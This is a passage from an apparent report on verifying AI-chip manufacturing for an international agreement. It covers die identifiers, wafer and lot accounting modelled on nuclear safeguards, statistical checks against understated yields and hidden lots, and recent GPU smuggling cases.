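| 1 | 7 | 0025, 0023 | 25, 23 | 37, 35 |
| 2 | 7 | 001F, 002F | Impossible | 31, 47 |
| 3 | 4 | 0022, 0036 | 22, 36 | 34, 54 |
| 4 | 17 | 003F, 0026 | Impossible | 63, 38 |

The F in two of the readings stands for 15, which isn't a decimal digit. An inspector who had only chips 1 and 3 would look up the wrong die sites without noticing. Another user replied that the manual was mistaken and that the coordinates were binary numbers with one bit for a minus sign. That would explain the readings, but it was the user's interpretation, not a correction from ST. ST's 2024 guide still describes the coordinates as BCD and doesn't specify which half is X and which is Y.

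The lot number is ambiguous too. Chip 4's lot is W3P256 if its bytes are read in the order the processor stores them, and 652P3W if they are read in reverse. The first three chips have matching lot characters, so an inspector could tell that chips 1 and 2 came from the same wafer without knowing the correct lot number or the dies' coordinates on the wafer. The inspector would need both to find the chips' test results.

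ST doesn't guarantee the identifier on every product. An ST support employee explained in a reply below the guide that chips in the cheaper STM32G0x0 family contain one, but the factory doesn't test it. If one of these identifiers is badly encoded or not unique, the customer has to deal with it. An inspector who found two such chips with the same number couldn't assume fraud.

To decode the identifiers, inspectors would need the maker's full encoding key, including the field positions, vendor and fab codes, character order, and the origin and direction of the coordinates. They should also test the key, for example by picking a few die sites on opposite sides of a wafer, watching the machine remove those dies, and checking that the decoded identifiers match the sites. Dies from several sites would expose swapped axes or a missing offset, which a single die near the centre might not.

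### What is public about data-centre AI chips

Nvidia's recent GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI) appear to have ECIDs, but the company has published little about them. The clearest evidence is *gpu*, a November 2025 patch by Popple and Fernandes for an open-source Linux driver. The patch defines the information that the driver receives from the GPU's firmware, including space for two records named "EcidManufacturingInfo", each made up of three 32-bit words (96 bits). John Hubbard, who reviewed the patch, mentioned testing on a GB200, one of Nvidia's data-centre products.

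The patch doesn't show what the 96 bits mean, and the driver uses only the GPU's name from the message. These ECIDs appear to have no public layout. It is also unclear whether the firmware supplies the original fields or a scrambled version, and whether a GPU on a finished board would respond to ECIDCODE. An inspector couldn't safely assume that the layout resembles the Tegra's just because Nvidia makes both.

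Owners normally see identifiers other than the ECID. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, its standard tool for monitoring GPUs, describes a board serial number, a universally unique identifier (UUID) and a per-device identifier (PDI), but doesn't explain how any of them relates to the ECID.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Where an inspector could find it | Published link to lot and wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
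| ECID | Usually one die | Fuses; a record from the GPU's firmware | None for data-centre GPUs |
| PDI | One GPU | nvidia-smi, as a 64-bit value | None |
| UUID | One GPU | nvidia-smi; not on any label | None |
| Serial number | One board | Printed label; nvidia-smi | None |

The serial number is the easiest to check because it is also on the outside of the board. Nvidia (2023) shows a bar code sticker on the back plate of an H100 and explains how to read the same number through the server's management controller, a small computer that can work without the main operating system. But a customs officer who recorded only serial numbers would be tracking boards rather than individual chips. Several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, and if someone moved a GPU to another board, its ECID would go with it but the label would stay on the old board.

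AMD also separates a GPU's unique ID from its serial number. The Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information* describes a unique ID that stays with the GPU when it moves to another machine, but doesn't describe the ID as containing a lot or wafer number. For some server cards, it also lists a serial number, which the driver reads from a memory chip on the board.

On some chips, users can read only a hashed ECID. A hash function turns its input into a fixed-length number that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, but there is no practical way to recover the input from the output. According to Nvidia's *System ECID Information*, software on the company's automotive chips can read a 512-bit hashed ECID if a configuration setting allows it. The value is the same at every reading, so it can identify the chip, but it has no lot, wafer or coordinate fields to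 decode.

Inspectors could still trace a hashed ECID if the maker gave them the original identifiers and the exact hashing method. The example has 160,000 declared die sites, so a laptop could hash an identifier for every site in well under a second and look for a match. If the method used a secret key that the maker refused to share, the inspectors would have to ask the maker to look up the chip. Nvidia's guide doesn't describe the method.

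A software update can also change the length of the value returned. Nvidia's *NvSys Structure Changes*, written for customers moving from its Orin chip to the newer Thor, explains that the reading function used to return 128 bits and now returns the full 512. An inspector who recorded the shorter value before the update couldn't match it directly to the longer one. Nvidia describes the old value as truncated, so comparing it with the corresponding 128 bits of the new value should solve the problem.

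In the design that Law describes, the tester can also store the fab, wafer and position information in readable form with a hash of it, instead of storing only the hash. If someone later changes a field, the hash no longer matches. This does not prevent someone from writing a false identifier to a blank chip, because they can calculate a matching hash for the false fields.

Nvidia's attestation system, in which a GPU signs a report about itself, also leaves out the manufacturing details. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the hardware model, an entity identifier and the firmware state, but no lot, wafer or die position.

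### Packages with several dies

The example chip has one large die, but a real AI chip can have many. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies, which do the calculations, on top of four base dies, which handle connections and memory traffic. The package also holds eight stacks of memory, so "the chip's identifier" could mean any of several numbers.

Lazar's *drm/amdgpu*, a change to AMD's Linux driver, creates space for up to eight identifiers for compute dies, eight for base dies and eight for the package as a whole. Lazar's *drm/amd/pm* then fills these in from what the code calls public serial numbers. An MI300X would have 12 numbers, one for each logic die. The driver uses the first base die's number for the package, which doesn't get one of its own.

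This would make cheating possible if inspectors registered only the package's number. The compute dies provide the computing power, and AMD makes them on a more advanced process than the base dies. Someone could put eight compute dies from an undeclared wafer on declared base dies, and the package would still show a declared number. The register would have to list all 12 dies so that inspectors could spot a package with four registered base dies and eight unknown compute dies. SC Magazine's *detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* suggests a similar measure against counterfeits, in which equipment makers combine the identities of individual dies into "fingerprints" for whole boards and systems.

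Even with a full list, inspectors would need to know which die's identifier the software was reporting. AMD's GPUs can operate as one large processor or as several smaller ones, called partitions. Huang (2025), in *drm/amdkfd*, found that every partition was reporting the same base die's identifier, and changed the driver so that each reported a compute die's identifier. Huang later restored the base die's identifier for the single-processor mode because the change had slowed that mode down. The same package could therefore report a different identifier after a driver update or a change of mode. An inspector would have to record the driver version and mode with each reading, or read the identifiers of all the dies directly.

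The two ECID records in Nvidia's firmware message might serve a similar purpose, since each GPU in a GB200 has two large dies, but Nvidia's code doesn't confirm that they do. If the second record were empty, inspectors would have an identifier for only half of the processing silicon in each package.

AMD's driver has no category for memory stacks, so it can't report any identifiers their makers may store in them. The memory usually comes from a different company and often from a different country, so its lot numbers would belong to another set of records. To trace a stack, inspectors would probably have to rely on the packaging company's record of which stack went into which package.

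## Reconciling the records with declared lots

An identifier connects one chip to one die site. To check a fab's whole output, inspectors would have to account for every die site on every declared wafer, including the sites that never produced a working chip, much as a warehouse auditor confirms that everything that came in has either gone out or is still there.

### The balance at each stage

The account follows the chips through four stages, with an equation for each:

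wafers started = wafers probed + wafers scrapped + wafers in process + wafers on hold

die sites on probed wafers = dies that passed wafer sort + dies that failed

dies that passed wafer sort = dies packaged + dies in storage + dies lost

packaged chips = chips that passed final test + chips that failed + chips still in process

A fab always has wafers in process because fabrication takes about three months. Engineers put wafers on hold when they want to investigate a problem before processing continues. Lost dies include any that crack when a machine lifts them off the tape.

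For lot 42 of the example, the figures might be:

| Stage | Number going in | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 25 wafers | 25 probed |
| Wafer sort | 1,600 die sites | 1,000 passed; 600 failed |
| Packaging | 1,000 dies | 980 packaged; 12 in storage; 8 lost |
| Final test | 980 chips | 940 passed; 25 failed; 15 in process |

Each row adds up, so an inspector can trace all 1,600 die sites to an outcome. Of these, 940 became working chips and 600 were rejected at wafer sort. The other 60 dies cracked, are in storage, are waiting for a test, or went into chips that failed a test.

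Some packaging plants already keep accounts this detailed. UTAC's *Public Site Security Target* (2021) describes "Zero Balancing" at the company's Indonesian plant, where staff trace each die on a wafer through the whole process. But according to Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026), most chip companies can't track single devices without slowing production. Siemens sells factory software as the remedy, so it has an interest in making the problem look common. The slowdown should also matter less for AI chips, since the example wafer has only 64 dies, while a wafer of small card chips can have thousands.

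### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts like this for decades. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary uses the term "material unaccounted for", or MUF, for the unexplained remainder:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added since, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books.

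Chip inspectors would need this version whenever they checked a calendar period instead of following a lot from start to finish. Suppose an OSAT starts a month with 30,000 good dies and receives 40,000 more. It ships 45,000 of them in finished chips, destroys 1,000 spoiled dies in front of inspectors, and has 23,900 left at the end of the month. MUF is (30,000 + 40,000 − 46,000) − 23,900, or 100 dies.

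Plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder or liquid, normally have some MUF because every measurement has an error. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. A plant that reprocessed 1,000 kg of plutonium would have an uncertainty of about 10 kg. For material that comes as separate items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure requires an investigation. Dies are separate items, so the OSAT would have to explain all 100. This standard is strict, but 100 working chips could fill six clusters of 16, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

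A company can also bring MUF to zero with false entries. The IAEA calls entries such as discards, losses and corrections "MUF tuners", because an operator can adjust them to get the MUF it wants if nobody verifies them. In the chip account, the equivalent entries are "scrapped", "failed" and "lost". The eight lost dies in lot 42 had all passed wafer sort. If the OSAT recorded eight lost dies for each of the 100 lots, 800 good dies could disappear while MUF stayed at zero. To verify the losses, inspectors would have to see the broken pieces.

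*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers an AI version of the inventory lists that countries send to the IAEA. Companies would list all the hardware in a data centre, including memory and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Fabs face the same obstacle and have more trade secrets to protect than data centres do. The IAEA partly addresses secrecy by letting a country ask for a separate account around a commercially sensitive step. At a fab, inspectors could count the wafers entering and leaving the fabrication area without seeing the process inside.

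### Lots that split and merge

Most mismatches in a real fab would be innocent. A lot may not keep the same 25 wafers from start to finish, and when it changes, wafers can seem to vanish or appear.

An experiment can split a lot several times. In an example from Critical Manufacturing's *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing* (2024), a white paper from a maker of factory software, ten of a lot's 25 wafers leave permanently for a different process flow. Two more leave and rejoin at a later oxidation step, where the software separates six wafers and puts them on hold.

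Suppose a fab splits ten of the 25 wafers in lot 43 into a new lot, 43A. An inspector who looked up only lot 43 would find 15 finished wafers and think ten were missing. Another might add the 25 wafers that started in lot 43 to the ten in lot 43A and count ten wafers twice. Both could correct their mistakes if the fab had declared both lot numbers. If the fab left 43A off its list, it would hide the 640 die sites on those ten wafers, and the entry in lot 43's history would look like a routine split.

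Merged lots cause the opposite confusion. *Multiproduct Lot Merging–Splitting Algorithms for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Bang, Kim and Choi, 2012) describes fabs that combine two or more lots when their next steps are identical, then separate them. While the 15 wafers left in lot 43 travelled with nine from lot 44, the machine logs might show one lot of 24. An inspector comparing those logs with the declarations would find one lot too few, although no wafers were missing.

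Engineering lots are another source of mismatches. Engineers use them to try out a new machine or a change to the process, and may cut up some of the wafers to examine them. Oracle's manual for its manufacturing software describes "non-standard" jobs that companies can use for testing, prototypes and rework when they don't need to calculate the cost of yield losses. Inspectors would need the records of these jobs, as well as the test files made in engineering mode.

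Rework raises the machine counts. If the lithography machine prints a pattern out of line, the fab can often strip off the light-sensitive coating and print the layer again. If two wafers in a lot of 25 were reworked, the machine's log would count 27 passes. A fab could also claim rework to explain two undeclared wafers. To tell the difference, an inspector could check whether the log has a stripping step and a second printing for the same two wafer numbers.

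Inspectors can avoid much of this trouble by counting wafers instead of lots. The factory software can identify each wafer separately, according to *Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), an online introduction by a writer with first-hand experience of a few older fabs. Inspectors could then require every split or merge to leave the total number of wafers unchanged. The IAEA has a similar rule for what it calls rebatching, which requires the operator to report the decrease in one batch and the matching increase in another at the same time.

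Oracle's software also allows a user to change a lot's quantity directly. A change from 25 wafers to 23 has no matching increase elsewhere, so inspectors would want to see the broken wafers or proof of their destruction. Lots become harder to trace once the wafers leave the fab. yieldWerx's *Ensuring Quality and Reliability in Global Supply Chains* attributes this mainly to suppliers naming lots and organising their data differently. yieldWerx sells software for joining such data, but its explanation is plausible. If the OSAT renamed lot 43A as job 7719, for example, inspectors would need a table connecting the two names.

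### How an understated yield hides chips

Even if inspectors resolve these differences and every equation balances, the fab could still have hidden thousands of chips. Suppose it declares a yield of 55 percent on the 100 lots when the true yield is 65 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that all 2,500 wafers reached wafer sort and that all the failures occurred there.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
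| Die sites | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Working chips | 88,000 | 104,000 |
| Rejects | 72,000 | 56,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0 | 0 |

The fab has hidden 16,000 working chips by recording them as rejects. Both columns add up to 160,000, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the false one.

Chip designers who send their work to outside fabs already face this problem. In one proposed defence, each chip stays locked until the designer supplies a key for it. Tehranipoor (2018), in *Hardware Metering*, points out that a fab could claim a low yield and ask for more keys than it needed, and the designer could not check the claim. In an alternative called Secure Split-Test, the fab sends the test results to the designer, who determines which chips passed and unlocks only those. This method assumes the designer is honest, but under an AI agreement, a government might control both the designer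 and the fab. Inspectors would therefore have to hold the keys, and every chip would need a lock in its design.

Random variation is too small to explain why the false yield is hard to detect. If the yields of individual lots vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average over 100 lots has a standard deviation of 5/√100, or 0.5 points, which is 800 chips. The 16,000 hidden chips are 20 times that.

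Real lots are unlikely to be fully independent because they go through the same machines, and a faulty machine can damage several lots in a row. If the correlation between any two lots were 0.2, the average would have a standard deviation of

5 × √((1 + 99 × 0.2)/100) = 2.3 points,

or about 3,600 chips. The fab's false figure would still be more than four standard deviations too low, so an inspector who knew that the process should yield 65 percent would notice it easily.

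If the fab subtracts ten percentage points from every lot's yield, the declared yields still rise and fall from lot to lot as real yields do. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random error, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, from systematic error, which doesn't. The fab's subtraction is a deliberate systematic error, so false records from another 100 lots would contain the same error.

General knowledge of chip making wouldn't settle the matter either. In the simplest model of yield, defects fall at random and one defect ruins a die, so the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. For a die of 8 square centimetres, a yield of 65 percent implies 0.054 defects per square centimetre, and 55 percent implies 0.075. A working fab could have either defect density. The model also ignores dies that the company can sell with a few faulty blocks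 switched off.

Inspectors could measure the yield themselves by choosing lots at random and watching the wafer sort. With ten lots, the standard deviation of the average would be about 1.6 points if the lots were independent, so a ten-point gap would stand out. If each wafer took 75 minutes, as wafer 7 did earlier, one tester would need 13 days for all 250 wafers. The fab might report the yield of the watched lots truthfully and understate it for the rest, but then the watched lots would average about ten points above the others. It might also make good dies fail during the visit by using dirty needles or stricter test limits. Inspectors could check for this by having some of the failed dies retested elsewhere.

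### Keeping and counting the rejects

Counting the declared rejects is a more direct check. If the fab has to keep them, it should have 72,000 rejected dies on hand, but it has only 56,000. The other 16,000 are working chips that were declared as rejects and sent to be packaged.

Rejects stay on the tape after the good dies are removed, so a missing reject leaves a visible gap. The declared figures imply an average of 28.8 rejects per tape, but the true average would be 22.4. For wafer 7, an inspector could lay the map over a photograph of the tape and look for an empty space where the map shows a reject. A camera could do this for all 2,500 wafers, so inspectors wouldn't need to rely on a sample to count the dies.

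Storage would be a small burden. At full wafer thickness, 72,000 dies of this size contain about 100 kg of silicon, although the frames that hold the tape would take up far more room. Persuading a company to keep scrap that contains its latest design would be harder. Plants that handle security chips already treat rejects as sensitive. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2022) lists rejected dies among the assets to protect at a Taiwanese site. The site prepares for threats including thieves looking for defective devices, bribed employees, and staff who send security products to ordinary disposal instead of controlled destruction.

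Outside evaluators also visit some wafer fabs. Germany's information security agency, BSI (2026), has certified the site security of the GlobalFoundries fab in Dresden until June 2028. Such schemes show that a fab can admit outsiders and document how it handles its wafers, but they mainly protect the company and its customers from thieves and spies. Under an AI agreement, the company itself might remove the dies, so inspectors would want their own seals on the store.

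Nuclear safeguards offer a model for the paperwork. The IAEA distinguishes measured discards, which the operator has disposed of in a form unsuitable for further nuclear use, from retained waste, which the operator stores because nobody can currently recover the material. Retained waste stays under safeguards. Rejected dies would fit the retained waste category, since a die that fails today's limits might be good enough for another product later.

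Inspectors would closely examine a random sample of rejects to check more than the number of dies. Of the 72,000 declared rejects, 16,000, or 22 percent, are missing or have something else in their place. The other 56,000 are genuine, so the probability that 12 randomly chosen rejects are all genuine is (56,000/72,000)¹², or 0.049. A sample of 12 therefore has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is missing or replaced.

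The IAEA's formula for such samples is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number that are defective and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With N = 72,000, D = 16,000 and β = 0.05, it gives 14. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the formula approximates the exact probability, which accounts for the difference between 14 and 12. The size of the sample rises steeply if the fab hides fewer chips:

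| Hidden chips | Share of declared rejects | Sample needed for a 95% chance (IAEA formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 22% | 14 |
| 800 | 1.1% | 270 |
| 32 | 0.04% | 6,435 |

Inspectors should choose the die sites only after the fab has handed over its wafer maps. Otherwise, the fab could change the maps to match whatever was on the tape. The IAEA uses a similar order at fuel plants, where operators submit data almost as they work and inspectors arrive at random on short notice. The fab would also have to hand over the chosen dies quickly, because with a few days' warning it might be able to find 12 convincing substitutes.

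The main weakness of this check is that a fab could plant substitutes. A blank piece of silicon could fill a gap in a photograph, but a microscope would expose it. Real rejects of the same design would be much more convincing, and a fab might have thousands left over from before the agreement. Inspectors would have to count or destroy those at the start. A company with two plants might also move the same rejects between them. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when operators do it with nuclear material, and responds by inspecting both sites at the same time.

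If the tester writes an identifier to each die before the die passes or fails, a substitute would usually show the wrong number. But some rejects are too faulty to read, and a fab could choose its substitutes from those. Inspectors should therefore compare the share of unreadable dies in the sample with the share recorded at wafer sort. They would also need the detailed test data to judge whether the recorded failures look real.

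A single missing die wouldn't prove cheating. If handling accidents removed 0.5 percent of the rejects, an honest fab would have about a 6 percent chance of having at least one die missing from a sample of 12. The inspectors could then take a larger sample, in which the proportion of missing or wrong dies would be near 22 percent at the cheating fab and near 0.5 percent at an honest one.

### A lot missing from every record

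Keeping rejects helps with lots that the fab has declared, but not with a 101st lot that it has left out. That lot isn't counted among the wafers started, so it causes no discrepancy in any equation, and its rejects don't appear on any list. At the true yield, it would contain 1,040 working chips.

A modern fab would struggle to run a lot without any record. *Semiconductor Fabs II* describes factory software that coordinates every lot and tracks its past and future steps. To hide a lot, the fab would more likely let the software track it under another product's name, or as an engineering lot, and remove it from the copy of the records it gave inspectors. The surrounding records might still contain traces, such as a gap in the lot numbers or an hour when a busy machine appeared idle, but fabs also have unused numbers and idle hours for ordinary reasons.

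Designers' records may not help because the designer might not know about the extra lot. According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020), a dishonest foundry can make surplus chips without the owner's knowledge and sell them on the grey market. Nuclear safeguards have had the same weakness on a larger scale. Baker found that an IAEA system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes involved all ended or were discovered before they produced a weapon. Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

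*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that if inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. A lot omitted from the declarations would undermine that argument, because its chips could join the hidden stock after the search. They would be difficult to find later. The paper estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and the 1,040 chips from one lot would need only about a tenth of that power.

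### Counting what the fab buys and ships

An omitted lot still uses materials, and other companies may have records of supplying them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would extend to the "key inputs to chip production". Suppose the example chip's package has six memory stacks and one substrate, the wired base underneath. With no spoilage, inspectors would expect these totals:

| Item | Needed for declared output | Extra for one omitted lot | Extra for the understated yield |
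|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 2,500 | 25 (1%) | None |
| Wafers received by the OSAT | 2,500 | 25 (1%) | None |
| Package substrates | 88,000 | 1,040 (1.2%) | 16,000 (18%) |
| Memory stacks | 528,000 | 6,240 (1.2%) | 96,000 (18%) |

Blank wafers are the earliest input, but counting them is a poor way to find one hidden lot of 25 wafers. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month uses the same kind of blank for many products, so 25 more would be about 0.1 percent of a month's supply. The fab also uses test wafers to check its machines, and it could list the hidden wafers as test wafers that later broke. Blank wafer counts can't reveal an understated yield, because the extra chips come from declared wafers.

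An OSAT's receipts are better evidence if the OSAT is independent of the fab. Smartflex, which assembles security chips into modules, records each wafer on arrival and gives it a code from its own system (Smartflex 2022). Inspectors could match such receipts to the fab's shipments, as the IAEA does for nuclear material moved between sites. If lot 101 reached the OSAT, its receipt would have no matching declaration. But the fab could send that lot to a different OSAT. When the fab does its own packaging, as TSMC often does for AI chips, the receipt and the shipping record come from the same company.

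Substrates and memory stacks are more useful because their numbers depend on how many chips the company packages. Counting them could expose an understated yield as well as an omitted lot. Each substrate is wired for one particular package, so the company would find it hard to explain 16,000 extra substrates as supplies for another product. Memory has fewer suppliers to monitor than substrates do, and Koopmanschap and Barten name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only producers of high-bandwidth memory. But one type of memory stack may suit several products, and inspectors would have to account for all of those products.

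Spoilage limits the precision of these counts. Packaging ruins some substrates and memory stacks, and the company may be the only one that knows how many. An uncertainty of two percentage points in the spoilage rate would amount to 10,560 memory stacks, enough for 1,760 chips. The chips from an omitted lot would fit within that margin, but the 16,000 from the understated yield would not. Inspectors could narrow the margin by requiring the company to keep its spoiled packages along with the rejected dies. They could then count every memory stack, and none should be missing.

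National or worldwide totals would be far too coarse to reveal an extra 1,040 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner. Inspectors would therefore need delivery records for individual packaging plants.

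Even those records could miss a hidden lot made with old supplies. A packaging plant could buy the 6,240 memory stacks for it before the agreement took effect, and no unusual deliveries would appear afterwards. Inspectors would need to count the stocks of memory and substrates on the first day, just as they would count the old rejects. They would also need to know who controls the suppliers. A government that controlled its own memory maker and packaging plant could have both falsify their delivery records to match the fab's declarations.

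## Tracing a deployed chip back to its fab, lot and wafer

Inspectors can test a fab's declarations against counts of wafers, rejects and memory stacks. They can also start with a chip already in a server and look for it in the fab's records. This would help them detect the omitted 101st lot, which changes none of the fab's totals. If the chips from that lot have true identifiers, the first one inspectors read will lead them to the undeclared lot.

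### Following one chip through the records

Suppose customs officers stop a shipment of servers, and inspectors read the ECID 61320094921C0A04 from one of the chips. With the maker's encoding key, they decode it to fab 12, lot K0042, wafer 7, X 5, Y 4. That lot is on the list of declared lots. In the sort file for wafer 7, the die at X 5, Y 4 failed its first test, passed the second and finished in bin 2, so it should be a saleable chip with a few blocks switched off. The packaging plant's records place it at row 3, column 2 of carrier C118, and the final test file has a passing result for the same ECID. According to the designer's sales records, the finished board went to a cloud company, which has declared it as installed in its data centre.

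All the records except the last agree. The fab and the packaging plant accounted for this die correctly, and the chip left its declared location after the sale, so the inspectors should question the cloud company. Without the trace, they might have suspected the fab of hiding a wafer lot.

Different companies hold the records, so inspectors would need a different kind of access at each step:

| Step | Access needed | What a match supports | What a mismatch may mean |
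|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ECID | The powered chip, with its test port or software the inspectors trust | The chip has a readable identifier | Damaged or blank fuses; a blocked port |
| Decode it | The maker's encoding key | The fab code, wafer number and die site are possible ones | Wrong key; invented identifier |
| Find the lot | The fab's declarations and production history | The fab declared the lot | Lot older than the agreement; renamed lot; undeclared lot |
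| Find the die | Wafer sort files from the designer, fab or OSAT | The die passed and could have become a chip | Misaligned map; later regrading; good die reported as scrap; copied identifier |
| Follow it through packaging | The OSAT's transfer records and final test files | The die went into a package that passed | Die falsely reported as lost or in storage |
| Find the owner | Sales and customs records; the register of owners | The chip is where its owner declared it | Theft, resale or smuggling |

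Inspectors should first rule out innocent explanations for a mismatch. If the chip had decoded to lot K0101, which isn't on the list, the lot might be older than the agreement or might be part of a declared lot that the fab split and renamed. The fab's production history should settle both points, since it records each lot's start date and the parent of any split lot. If neither explanation fits, inspectors have found an undeclared lot with 1,600 die sites from a single chip. At the true yield of 65 percent, they would have another 1,039 working chips to look for.

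A chip that traces to X 10, Y 4 on wafer 7 is harder to explain, because the sort file lists that die as a reject with faulty logic. The inspectors may be reading the wafer map in the wrong orientation, or the designer may have relaxed its test limits and recovered some rejects, in which case there should be a record of the new test program and the new grade. Otherwise, either the fab sold a die it had reported as scrap or someone wrote that die's identifier into another chip. Testing the chip would narrow this down. If the recorded fault is still there and the chip works around it, the chip is probably the rejected die. If the logic is perfect, the test record is false or the chip is a different one.

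Inspectors should obtain the records before they reveal which chip they have found. If they ask the fab to look up lot K0042, wafer 7, X 5, Y 4, the fab learns which entry they will examine and could edit it. Inspectors can't avoid this disclosure if the maker hashes its identifiers with a key it won't share.

Reading the identifiers of chips in service could also expose an understated yield. In the earlier example, the fab hid 16,000 of its 104,000 working chips by reporting them as rejects. If all 104,000 went to data centres that inspectors could visit, and each had its true identifier, a random sample of 18 would have a 95 percent chance of including a chip from a die site on the reject list. The omitted lot had only 1,040 chips among about 105,000, so inspectors would need to sample about 300 for the same chance of finding one. However, a cheat would have little reason to install hidden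 chips where inspectors take samples. Fewer chips turn up through seizures, resale or informants, but each is more likely to be one that somebody wanted to hide.

Even a complete match can't rule out that someone copied the identifier from another chip.

### Swapped labels in smuggling cases

Export-control investigators already have to establish whether equipment is where its buyer says it is. In several recent American cases, people changed the labels or paperwork, which is much easier than changing a number fused into a die.

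A case worth about $2.5 billion concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They also allege that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, to satisfy auditors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, but prosecutors say these were dummies.

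The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Just before it, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. His sentencing is due in September 2027. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, a third defendant remains at large, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

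Inspectors could have exposed these non-working dummies without an ECID by trying to switch them on. If only 5 percent of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, switching on about 60 chosen at random would have given a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Reading the ECIDs on the dies would have mattered more against a better-prepared smuggler, who might have filled the boxes with working servers containing older GPUs, or borrowed genuine servers from another warehouse for the day. These would switch on normally, and their stickers could carry the expected serial numbers. Inspectors could compare each sticker with the serial number stored on the board, but a smuggler able to rewrite the board's memory could make the two match. The ECIDs would still belong to other GPUs, but to notice this, inspectors would need a reliable way to read them and a list, supplied by the chip's designer, of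 the ECIDs it had shipped to that buyer.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a second case involving relabelling. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The owner and others had used falsified shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts.

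A customs officer who opened one of those boxes would have found an unfamiliar brand. With a computer to power the GPU and Nvidia's help decoding the ECID, the officer could have traced the GPU to a wafer and, through Nvidia's sales records, to its first buyer. According to the complaint, the smugglers obtained GPUs through straw purchasers, who buy goods for a hidden customer, so the trace would have led to one of them but would not have identified the intended recipient in China.

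Investigators have also used sales records directly. In a statement on the Singaporean company Megaspeed, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed to check on the equipment. These are the last steps of the trace and don't link the chips to a lot or wafer. Neither the statement nor the Justice Department's two accounts of the smuggling cases mention chip identifiers, although the Super Micro account mentions serial number stickers.

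In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) judges on-site inspections effective but expensive, so best kept for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but the buyer could stage them or use AI to create the footage. A chip's location can also be estimated from how quickly it responds to servers in known places, but only while the chip is running. Avellar points out that this gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in a warehouse, so someone would have had to unbox them and connect them to power before using this method.

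### The Huawei Ascend 910B

The best-known case of tracing an AI chip to its fab involves the Ascend series, designed by Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US trade restrictions. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until the restrictions took effect in 2020. Observers assumed that SMIC, China's leading foundry, made the later Ascend 910B.

In October 2024, people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, had found a TSMC-made die in the 910B (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, 2024). According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, TechInsights identified the process as N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology designed for high clock speeds. The packaging resembled TSMC's method of mounting a die and its memory on shared silicon,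 but the analysts suspected a Chinese copy. The epoxy casting helped them distinguish the packaging from Samsung's and Intel's.

The teardown identified the process but not how the dies reached Huawei. heise online's *Surprise* lists three possibilities: Huawei was using dies it had stockpiled by 2020, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through third parties, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology more closely than anyone expected. TechInsights had previously attributed one of Huawei's phone chips to SMIC without difficulty, even though SMIC had copied TSMC's earlier 7-nanometre process. That was some evidence against the third explanation.

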